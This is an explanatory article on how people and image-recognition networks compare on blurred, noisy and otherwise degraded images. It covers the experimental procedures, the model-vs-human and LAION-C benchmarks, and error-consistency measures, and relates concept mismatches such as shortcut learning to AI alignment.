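# What human-machine gaps in recognizing degraded images reveal about learned concepts

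## How people and networks are tested on the same damaged images

Degraded images are pictures with information removed or interference added, such as photographs that are blurred, faint, covered in random noise or missing parts. People can still name the objects in many of them. Since the mid-2010s, vision scientists have shown such images to people and to neural networks, which are computer programs that learn to label pictures from examples, and compared the answers. They want networks that work reliably outside the laboratory, and they want to know whether a network that labels pictures correctly has learned the same thing about cats and chairs as people have.

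In an early experiment, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed people clear colour photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked which of 16 things they saw. People labelled 77.5% of the cat photographs "cat", and VGG-16, a well-known network of the period, labelled 96.8% of them "cat". The experimenters then added noise. At a level where people still labelled a little under half of all images correctly, another network, AlexNet, answered "bottle" for 92% of them, whatever they showed. Later models do far better, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that the best of them matched or beat the best human observers on most of its tests. But whichever is more accurate, people and networks may reach the label "cat" in different ways, and their answers on clear photographs would not reveal the difference.

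This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because people instruct these systems in words that the systems may apply by different rules. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites a network for which "wolf" had come to mean the snow in the background of wolf photographs. As long as every wolf stood in snow, nobody could have detected this from the network's labels. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that people's values depend on the concepts they think with, so a system that infers those values but ignores differences in concepts can get them systematically wrong. Such mismatches would be rarer if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right that very different learners tend to settle on the same concepts. Degraded images are one way to look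 for mismatches, because they separate kinds of evidence that appear together in a clear photograph.

### Three senses of "concept"

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts" and present the view that they are mental representations as the default in cognitive science. This account is too coarse for experiments with images, where "the concept of a cat" can mean which things get the label "cat", which evidence determines the label (such as the outline, the fur or the sofa underneath), or how the brain or network represents the category.

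If a person and a network give an image the same label, we can infer very little about whether they used the same evidence or represent the image in the same way. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine illustrated this problem with a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word may mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in a rabbit's existence, and all of these fit everything the linguist observes. The snow network is a more ordinary case, because a new photograph, such as one of a wolf in a meadow, would reveal its reliance on snow.

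A recognition test directly measures only the labels an observer gives to the images in the test. To find out what evidence the observer used, the experimenter removes or alters one kind of evidence and sees whether the answers change. Measures such as shape bias, which sets an object's shape against its surface texture, work this way. Recognition tests reveal even less directly how an observer represents what it sees. Researchers study representation by comparing the internal activity of two systems, but Rane and colleagues warn that even a good match does not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

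A wrong label can also mislead researchers about what a person or network is able to recognize. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on one occasion under particular constraints. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) asks when a difference in behaviour between people and machines reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is only superficial. Much of the design of the damaged-image experiments is meant to keep out superficial differences.

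### The models

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and outputs a probability for every label on a fixed list. Most of the networks in these studies use a list from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. Its yearly contest used 1,000 fine-grained categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and people find that list hard to work with. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports an estimated error of 5.1% for a human annotator who labelled contest images by choosing five categories for each from the full list.

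Convolutional networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet and VGG-16, process an image through successive layers of filters, each applied to a small area at a time. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and combines information across all of them from the start. Vision-language models learn from images together with text. They include CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and chatbots that accept pictures.

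An image is out-of-distribution for a model when it is unlike the data the model was trained on. A heavily blurred photograph may therefore be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet but ordinary for one trained on a large part of the web.

### One trial, step by step

Most of the comparisons follow a University of Tübingen procedure described in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). The observer sits in a dark chamber with their chin on a rest, 123 cm from a calibrated screen. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to draw the eyes to the centre. The image, about 6.5 cm across, then appears for 200 milliseconds, and a patch of noise immediately replaces it for another 200 milliseconds. Then 16 icons appear for 1,500 milliseconds, and the observer clicks on one. The icons stand for five animals (dog, cat,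 bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). Observers guess if they are unsure, and can change their answer until the icons disappear. Trials with no click, about 2% of the total, count as errors. Each trial takes 2.2 seconds, and a typical session of 1,280 trials lasts 47 minutes without breaks.

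The noise patch, or mask, is meant to limit feedback in the viewer's brain, the signals sent from later stages of vision back to earlier ones. Feedback could help the brain work out a poor image after the first forward sweep, whereas standard image networks pass information only once, from input to output. Geirhos and colleagues use a mask with a 1/f spectrum, in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, much as in natural photographs. They state that such a mask reduces feedback as far as a behavioural experiment can, but how far that is remains uncertain. They acknowledge that the underlying argument, which infers a single forward sweep from the speed of recognition, has critics, and they made the mask stronger halfway through their twelve experiments.

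Most degradations are applied at graded strengths, which makes these tests a form of psychophysics, the controlled measurement of how responses change as a stimulus varies. The contrast test replaces each pixel's brightness *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with *cx* + (1 − *c*)/2. The image is intact at *c* = 1 and almost uniform grey at *c* = 0.01. Testing at eight contrast levels gives a curve of accuracy against contrast for each person and each network.

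In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used this procedure to build the model-vs-human benchmark, a public set of 17 degraded or altered image collections with answers from 90 observers in 85,120 trials. They adapted twelve of the collections from the 2018 work but gathered new human answers for them, because the earlier experiments had shown each observer different images. Showing everyone the same images let researchers check whether a model and a person fail on the same picture. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) still relies on this benchmark.

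### From 1,000 classes to 16 answers

People tend to call a picture "dog" where ImageNet's label would be "German shepherd". The 16 categories are everyday names like "dog", so the experimenters have to convert the network's output into these categories before comparing it with the category a person clicked. WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things, links 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to one of the 16 categories. The experimenters discard the probabilities for the other 773 classes, combine the remaining ones within each category, and take the category with the highest result as the network's answer.

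A network's answer can depend on how its probabilities for the 1,000 classes are combined into 16 categories. In their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues describe adding the probabilities, while the 2021 benchmark averages them. Suppose a network gives 30% of its probability to a hundred dog breeds and 10% to five kinds of cat. The sum favours "dog", 30% to 10%, but the average is 0.3% per dog breed and 2% per kind of cat, which favours "cat". Bayes' rule supports averaging. If the 1,000 classes were equally common in training, the probability a network gives to a class is proportional to how well the image fits that class, and the fit to "dog" in general is the average over the breeds. All 16 categories are equally common in the test, so the category with the highest average is the most probable. Adding would assume that dogs appear more often because the list has more classes for them.

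Geirhos and colleagues decided against retraining the network's last layer to give 16 answers because retraining involves many choices that could bias the outcome, and because that layer holds more than half of the adjustable numbers in one small network.

Chatbots don't need this conversion. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro written instructions that listed 16 categories with examples of each. The models had to answer in one word and give their best guess even when nothing was recognisable.

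With 16 options and equally many images of each, an observer who clicks at random is right 6.25% of the time. An accuracy near this chance level means that the observer is getting almost no information from the image. A network that answers "bottle" every time also scores exactly 6.25%. To tell random answers from a single repeated one, Geirhos and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers in their 2017 study, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers that goes to each category. Entropy is 4 bits when all 16 categories are used equally and 0 when every answer is the same. The benchmark leaves out conditions in which people average below 20%, on the grounds that comparing a model's errors with guesses makes little sense.

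### What could tilt the comparison

Viewing time is the most obvious candidate. People are less accurate when they see an image for only 200 milliseconds, even if the photograph is clear, and this probably explains part of the 77.5% for cats. Geirhos and colleagues suspected in 2017 that some ImageNet pictures contain small animals that are hard to tell apart at a glance. Because people wrote the labels, they added, people with unlimited time and enough training would match the networks on such pictures. Li and colleagues showed each image for 2.5 seconds, gave observers another 2 seconds to answer, and don't mention a mask. Their human scores therefore include the benefit of feedback processing and eye movements, while scores from the masked procedure are closer to first impressions. A model that beats people under one procedure may not beat them under the other.

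Each 2018 experiment had only three to six observers, all students, and one of the study's authors took part in most of the experiments. Geirhos and colleagues defend this as standard practice in psychophysics, arguing that a few people doing many trials in a laboratory, with exact timing and a calibrated screen, yield cleaner data than a crowd working at home. That is a good reason to trust the measurements, but a weaker reason to treat a handful of students in their late teens and twenties as representative of humans in general. Scores also vary between individuals. The best of Li and colleagues' 19 observers scored 55.2% and the average was 47.0%, so whether a model that scores 50% is above "human level" depends on whether it is compared with the average observer or the best one.

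Forced choice makes answers easy to score, but it hides information about both people and networks. Neither can answer "I don't know" or "some sort of animal". If a network gives its highest probability to a class outside the 16, the conversion discards that result and selects the most probable of the 16. The format also cannot show which images a person or a network would call "cat" if free to name anything.

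Small details of presentation can also affect the results. In the first batch of the 2018 experiments, people saw images of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224. In the contrast experiment, people scored 2.68 percentage points higher when the experimenters avoided lossy compression, and the networks improved too. Mixing all noise levels at random, as these experiments do, probably lowers human accuracy compared with showing one level at a time. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) re-examined a difference in object recognition that earlier work had reported. When they made the conditions more equal for humans and machines, the difference did not hold.

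*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may receive instructions and practice before a test, while language models start with neither. In the 2021 vision experiments, people had 320 practice trials with feedback, all on undistorted pictures. Li and colleagues used different distortions for practice than for the test. People therefore learned the task beforehand but had to learn the test distortions during the test itself.

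Prior visual experience is harder to equalise. People have looked through fog and snow, which might give them an advantage over a network trained on clean photographs. Geirhos and colleagues addressed this in 2017 by testing both on eidolons, computer-generated distortions that scramble an image in ways people are unlikely to have seen before. People still did considerably better than the three networks. This makes it hard to attribute their whole lead to familiarity, though experience with other kinds of poor images may still have helped.

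Since then, the objection has reversed: a high score on the older tests may show only that the model has seen the same kinds of damage before. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images like those modern models learn from, and easily found pictures with the blur, noise and compression damage used in those tests. They therefore built six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web, including photographs rebuilt as mosaics of other photographs and objects covered with hundreds of small stickers.

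## Accuracy as images get worse: from a human lead to a machine lead

By 2017 the best networks labelled clear photographs about as accurately as people did, and researchers began to ask whether networks could also recognize objects in degraded ones. If people and networks failed at the same level of degradation, the image had probably lost the information needed to name the object. But if people could still name the object when networks couldn't, the information was still there and the networks weren't using it.

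Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested this with photographs of ten dog breeds chosen because they are hard to tell apart. They blurred the photographs or added random noise, at five strengths each. They recruited 15 people through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk and dropped one who scored 8% on clear pictures. Participants had unlimited time and could look at example photographs of each breed while deciding. They saw the most degraded version of each picture first, and saw a milder version only if they had answered wrong, so they couldn't identify a degraded picture by remembering a clearer one.

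The three networks in the study roughly matched people on clear pictures but fell far behind on blurred and noisy ones. Further training on pictures with the same kind of damage, called fine-tuning, raised the networks' accuracy but left it well below people's. People lost accuracy faster with blur than with noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern.

Unlimited viewing time might explain some of this lead. To test this, Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, showed each picture to eight people in a laboratory for a tenth of a second, too briefly for eye movements. They also used easier categories, such as elephants and flamingos. People still did far better than networks trained on clear pictures. Networks tuned on degraded pictures came close to people at most levels of degradation and trailed clearly only at the strongest.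 Longer viewing therefore can't account for the human lead over networks trained on clear pictures, although it may have added to the lead over tuned networks in the dog experiment.

### Twelve degradations

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues widened the comparison to twelve types of degradation and 82,880 human trials. They tested ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The human lead varied greatly with the type of degradation.

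People and machines were almost equally accurate when the experimenters changed only colour, by converting photographs to greyscale or by swapping each colour for its opposite at the same brightness. People led by a small margin on low contrast, power equalisation (which gives every photograph the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns) and phase noise (which shifts those patterns out of position by random amounts). They led by more on the remaining seven degradations: uniform noise (a random number added to every pixel), blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), rotation by quarter turns, and three versions of the scrambled eidolon images.

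As the images got worse, people's wrong answers stayed spread over the 16 categories, while the networks' increasingly fell into one or two. With strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle", much as AlexNet had done the year before. With phase noise it favoured "dog" or "bird". How often each category appeared in training didn't fully explain these preferences, and they changed with the type of distortion, so the network seems to have treated the distortion itself as evidence for a category. To reduce this bias, Geirhos and colleagues considered drawing the network's answer at random according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable category. This spread the answers out but made far more of them wrong.

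Dodge and Karam's untuned networks showed a similar bias, assigning most of the heavily damaged dog images to one or two breeds. They did this much less after fine-tuning on images with the same kind of damage, so the bias is partly due to unfamiliar input.

### Training on the damage itself

If the networks did poorly because the damage was unfamiliar, training them on damaged images should help. Geirhos and colleagues trained nine networks from scratch, each on one version of the images: ordinary colour photographs, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise. All nine were 50-layer ResNets with 16 outputs, one per category. During training, the strength of the damage varied randomly across the levels used in the test.

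Each specialist beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, wherever human scores were available. This shows that neither the networks' design nor their standard training prevented them from recognising badly damaged images, and that people fail to use some of the usable information in such images, at least in a 200-millisecond glance. Dodge and Karam's tuned networks did not beat people, but their clear training set contained only 250 photographs, whereas the specialists trained on about a fifth of ImageNet.

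The specialist networks did badly on distortions they hadn't been trained on. Training on one distortion improved accuracy slightly on a few others and reduced it on some. The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel somewhat lighter or darker. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Geirhos and colleagues did not measure people on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that human accuracy would be similar for both.

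More variety in training did not solve the problem. Networks trained on uniform noise and one other distortion improved somewhat, but they also trained for twice as long, which may explain most of the gain. Two other networks each trained on eight kinds of image at once, with one of the two types of noise left out. They reached high accuracy on every kind they had trained on, but only 11 to 14% on the noise left out. Chance is 6.25%, and a network specialized in that noise scored above 70%.

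The specialist gave dogs the label "dog" on salt-and-pepper images, so a test confined to that noise would have suggested a robust concept of a dog. Under uniform noise it no longer did so, although the dogs were the same. The network must have relied on something that survives one kind of noise and not the other. The experiment doesn't identify it, but the construction of the images suggests a candidate. The experimenters first reduced contrast to 30%, which put every original pixel in a middle band of greys. Salt-and-pepper noise then adds pixels that are fully black or white, and a network could learn to ignore those and use the rest. Uniform noise leaves no clean pixels to use. Such a rule, which has nothing to do with dogs, would produce excellent scores under salt-and-pepper noise and useless ones under uniform noise.

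### New damage for models trained on the web

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, was for several years the standard test of how well a network recognizes images with types of damage it wasn't trained on. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as heavy compression to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. The test suits models trained on web images less well than networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean pictures, because web images already include such damage.

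Li and colleagues measured this ageing in 2025 with the Fréchet inception distance, which is based on how much two sets of images differ in a network's internal features. ImageNet-C was about 40 from the LAION web images, and their own LAION-C was about 70 from them. Model scores on ImageNet-C had also clustered near the top, while scores on LAION-C still varied widely.

LAION-C applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to 4,368 photographs in 16 categories, giving 131,040 images. Li and colleagues chose the range of strengths so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would fall to chance at the strongest level. They tested 58 vision models on the images, and tested the chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The last column gives the highest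 score among the 18 models whose results Li and colleagues list by distortion.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Tiles cut from other photographs, matched by colour, replace it | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical Lines | Short, bent line segments redraw it | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
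| Luminance Checkerboard | A grid of squares becomes alternately lighter and darker | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars cover it | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs cover it | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best models and the best people were close in accuracy. People beat most of the models on Mosaic and Glitched, and they beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best models were far ahead, even though people had 2.5 seconds to view each image.

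Each observer saw two distortions, with five blocks of 60 images for each, so only about six of the observers saw any given distortion. The overall 55.2% for the "best human observer" averages the top scores from the six distortions, so no single person achieved it. With so few observers, the three-point gap on Vertical Lines is hard to interpret, unlike the 35-point gap on the checkerboard.

The two chatbots, both released in 2024, showed the same split less clearly. GPT-4o scored below the average person on Mosaic and Glitched and slightly above on Vertical Lines, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below on all three. Both beat the best person on the other distortions, though by only a point or two on Stickers. Some of their explanations show how local detail misled them. Given a mosaic of a fruit, GPT-4o answered "butterfly" because many of the pictures in the tiles seemed to contain butterflies.

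To test whether the low scores meant that the distortions had destroyed the images, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, and hardly changed on clear photographs. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of the distorted images therefore still held enough information to identify the category. Li and colleagues suspect that the tuned model got much of this information from features that people would not use. They advise against training on LAION-C to make models more robust, because that would spoil it as a test.

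### Better generalisation or wider exposure?

Models may have caught up because they became better at recognising objects despite damage of any kind to the image, or because they have seen so many kinds of damage that few tests are new to them.

Exposure is clearly enough in some cases. The 2018 specialists beat people after training on the right distortion, and the tuned transformer did the same on LAION-C. Li and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Mintun and colleagues, which found that popular methods of training networks on altered images to make them robust did well on ImageNet-C only because the alterations resembled those in the test.

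The better evidence for generalisation is that models do well on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. One vision transformer scored 47.1% on LAION-C, about the same as the average person's 47.0%, without training on a web-scale collection. It was trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the usual 1,000-class set but still curated. The two best models, both from the EVA family, reached about 67%, while older convolutional networks trained only on the 1,000-class set mostly scored between 19 and 24%. These groups differ in size, design and training method as well as in data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most. But exposure to blurry snapshots can't easily explain a score of 67% on such odd images.

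A distortion that is rare on the web can still resemble something in training. The EVA models learned partly by masked image modelling, in which the training program hides patches of a picture and the model predicts what is missing. Li and colleagues suggest that this may have prepared such models to recognize covered objects. Results from BEiT-v2, another family trained by masking, only partly support this idea. Its large version scored 43.8% on Stickers, well above the best person, but 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, where the average person scored 34.3%. Both distortions hide most of the object, yet the model did well on only one, much like the networks that could recognize objects through one kind of noise but not the other.

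Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest. Some models still answer correctly at the strongest level, and Li and colleagues attribute this to cues in the background. A model that named a hidden boat from the water around it would have coped with a new kind of damage, but by using the same sort of evidence that tied "wolf" to snow. The researchers therefore describe the best models as using several strategies at once, some of them unlike those of people.

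Exposure is thus a good explanation for much of the progress on blur, noise and compression, but it is unlikely to explain all of the progress on LAION-C. The newer models seem to handle unfamiliar damage better than their predecessors did, though accuracy can't show whether they do so by recognising objects better.

### Multimodal models in 2026

On ordinary blur, recent models have caught up with people but not overtaken them. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on the blurred greyscale photographs from the model-vs-human benchmark, with 160 photographs at each of eight levels. Chen divided the accuracy each model lost by the accuracy people lost, so a model that lost 25 points where people lost 50 would score 0.5. He counted the losses as equal when the 90% confidence interval for this ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25.

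Seven models passed, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. At a blur equivalent to 20/165 vision, where a viewer must stand at 20 feet to see what most people see at 165, Gemini named 61% of the objects, while people named 59%. Chen also measured how much blur brought accuracy halfway down to chance, and no model tolerated more blur than people did.

This parity does not establish the best that people or models can do. The human data come from four observers who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and people with more time might do better. The images also allow higher accuracy than the models reached, because the 2018 specialist model trained on blur extracted more from such pictures than people could.

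Older models also struggled with blur. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the same benchmark with convolutional networks, vision transformers and early vision-language models such as CLIP. A ten-pixel blur and a contrast of 5% can't be compared directly, so the researchers ranked all 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much each reduced human accuracy. Models usually beat people on clear and lightly altered pictures, but people often did better under strong blur. Human accuracy also varied less than model accuracy across types of distortion.

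Several other 2026 studies tested chatbots on damaged images without a human comparison, so they show which kinds of damage still cause trouble but not whether humans or machines are ahead. Noise and compression often do little harm. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on 133 altered versions of two sets of questions about images. On the more visual set, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resampling the image or warping it like rubber. Flipping a picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at full strength.

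*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) found a similar problem with orientation when eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described scientific figures. Rotation lowered the quality of the descriptions by 19.4 points, compared with 4 to 7 points for low contrast and almost nothing for noise. Rotation was already among the distortions with the widest human leads in 2018. However, figures and charts contain text and labelled axes, so describing a rotated figure is a different problem from recognizing a rotated object.

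How much a given blur reduces accuracy depends on how fine the needed detail is. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 diagrams exactly, both before and after a moderate blur. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), two leading models, including GPT-5.5, could still find a target letter among others when blur had reduced the letters to smears a few pixels wide. But Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, found that blur and occlusion could reduce most of the 25 open models they tested to chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their tasks included reading text and finding small details in large pictures, which strong blur can make impossible for anyone.

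Small differences between such studies deserve little weight. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a chatbot's score on ordinary ImageNet photographs depends on minor choices such as the order of the images and how many it receives at once. Correcting faulty labels in the test raised some scores by up to 10.8 points, more than the gap between the best model and the best person on three of LAION-C's six distortions.

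## Whether people and models fail on the same images

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different images. Suppose a person and a model each recognize 80 of 100 blurred photographs. If they miss the same 20, blur probably hides something that both need. If the model misses 20 that the person finds easy, they probably use different evidence and score the same by coincidence.

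In 1964, David Green, a psychologist who studied hearing, similarly wanted psychophysics to predict people's responses to individual stimuli. He expected accuracy to stop being useful for judging models of perception once the models became good enough. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this idea to people and image networks in *Beyond accuracy*, using a measure they called error consistency.

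### How error consistency works

Two observers agree on an image if both label it correctly or both label it wrongly. Accurate observers agree often for trivial reasons: if each is right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never miss the same one. Error consistency therefore subtracts the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance. It uses Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare people who classify the same things:

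κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person labels 80% of the images correctly and a model 90%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 0.74. If they actually agree on 80% of the images, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. In a set of 100 images, they would both mislabel 5, compared with 2 expected by chance.

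κ is 0 when errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. It is negative when they tend to miss different ones.

κ can't reach 1 in this example because the person misses 20 of the 100 images and the model misses 10. Even if the person also misses all 10 of the model's images, the two still disagree on the person's other 10. Agreement therefore can't exceed 0.90, and κ can't exceed 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62. In general, agreement can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies.

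Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) gave κ a more intuitive meaning in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They considered a model that copies whether a person is right or wrong on some share of the images and, on the rest, is right or wrong at random with the same accuracy as the person. They proved that κ equals the share copied, so a κ of 0.3 between two equally accurate observers is what we would expect if one copied the other on 30% of the images.

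κ ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person calls a blurred bear a dog and a model calls it a bottle, they count as agreeing. Nor does a high κ prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps. They treat similar errors as a necessary sign of a shared strategy, but not a sufficient one. Even two people who see in the same way will make some careless mistakes on different images, so the fair target for a model is the κ between two people, not 1.

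### Convolutional networks in 2020

The 2020 study compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The altered images were silhouettes, line drawings made by an edge detector, and cue conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On cue conflict images, the shape's category counted as the correct answer.

On those images, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.08 between people and AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network. Across the 16 networks, those that were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on cue conflict images or line drawings.

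Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. Unlike the other networks, it has recurrent connections, which let it process an image in repeated steps. At the time, it had the top score on Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well models match brain recordings and behaviour. Yet its κ with people was also 0.07, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The highest κ in the study, 0.79, was between a network with 18 layers and one with 121.

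Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. The near-zero κ in these tests is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it mostly reflects how much less accurate the networks were than people. People named the shape in about 78% of the cue conflict images and ResNet-50 named it in 18%, so κ could not have been higher than about 0.12. The observed 0.07 was more than half of that maximum. On line drawings, where people scored 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, the maximum was about 0.05.

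Silhouettes allow a fairer comparison. ResNet-50 recognized 54% of them and people recognized 75%, so κ could be at most about 0.55. Silhouettes were also the only altered set on which the networks' consistency with people was not close to zero. The similarity among networks is better established, because CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were equally accurate on cue conflict images, so their κ could have been as high as 1.

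### Fifty-two models in 2021

The model-vs-human benchmark extended the comparison to more models and more kinds of image. It includes twelve types of degradation applied at graded strengths, as well as sketches, stylized images (photographs repainted in the style of a painting), and the three altered sets from the 2020 study. Geirhos and colleagues compared the human answers with those of 52 models. They calculated κ separately for each person and each strength of degradation, then averaged the results so that all 17 image sets counted equally.

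The table shows some of the models. The human figures come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, which reanalysed the benchmark.

| Observer | Training images | Accuracy (%) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | – | 72 | 0.43 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83 | 0.17 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 14 million | 73 | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71 | 0.28 |
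| ResNet-50 (SWSL training) | 940 million | 68 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M training) | 14 million | 65 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 (standard training) | 1.3 million | 56 | 0.21 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43 | 0.17 |

The best models matched people in accuracy, but no model's κ with people came near the 0.43 that people had with each other. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, and AlexNet, one of the least accurate, had almost the same κ with people. AlexNet's was low because it failed on many images that people recognized, and Noisy Student's because it recognized many that people missed.

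Unequal accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In a given test condition, CLIP's accuracy typically differed from a person's by about 15 percentage points. If the person scored 72% and CLIP scored 87%, κ could be as high as 0.56, twice the value measured for CLIP.

The 17 image sets fell into two groups. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflict images and blurred images, people were generally more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. On sketches, CLIP and a few other models trained on very large datasets made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks. On the other twelve sets, the best models beat people, and more accurate models did not have a higher κ.

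Part of this split follows from how κ is calculated. As a model that trails people improves, its accuracy approaches theirs, which raises the highest κ it can reach. Improvement has the opposite effect on a model that already leads, because it widens the accuracy gap. The rise on the first five sets is still progress, because the models came to recognize images that people recognize, but it doesn't show that they recognize them the way people do.

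Geirhos and colleagues used a regression across the 52 models to look for what drives κ. κ tended to be higher in models with larger training sets, and higher in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. Some individual comparisons don't fit the trend for training set size. The ResNet-50 trained on 14 million images had a higher κ than the standard version, but the one trained on 940 million did not. For ViT-L, going from 1.3 million to 14 million images lowered κ slightly, from 0.22 to 0.21, while accuracy rose.

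CLIP did better than the amount of its training data would suggest, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the quality of its labels was the cause, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. They had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but this made little difference. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer also did poorly. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the combination of CLIP's training method and its architecture. Some adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them, had a relatively human-like pattern of errors (a κ of 0.24) despite an accuracy of only 50 to 53%.

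### Why different models make the same errors

Most models agreed with each other far more than they agreed with people, even when their designs were very different. On sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 0.67 between ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that models trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training set but isn't part of the object, like the snow behind the wolves.

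If they are right, changing the training images should alter a model's errors more than changing its design. To test this, they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an identical network trained on stylized photographs. The two networks had a κ of 0.44 on sketches and only 0.10 on line drawings, where ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had reached 0.68. The training images mattered much less on silhouettes, where the two ResNets still had a κ of 0.67.

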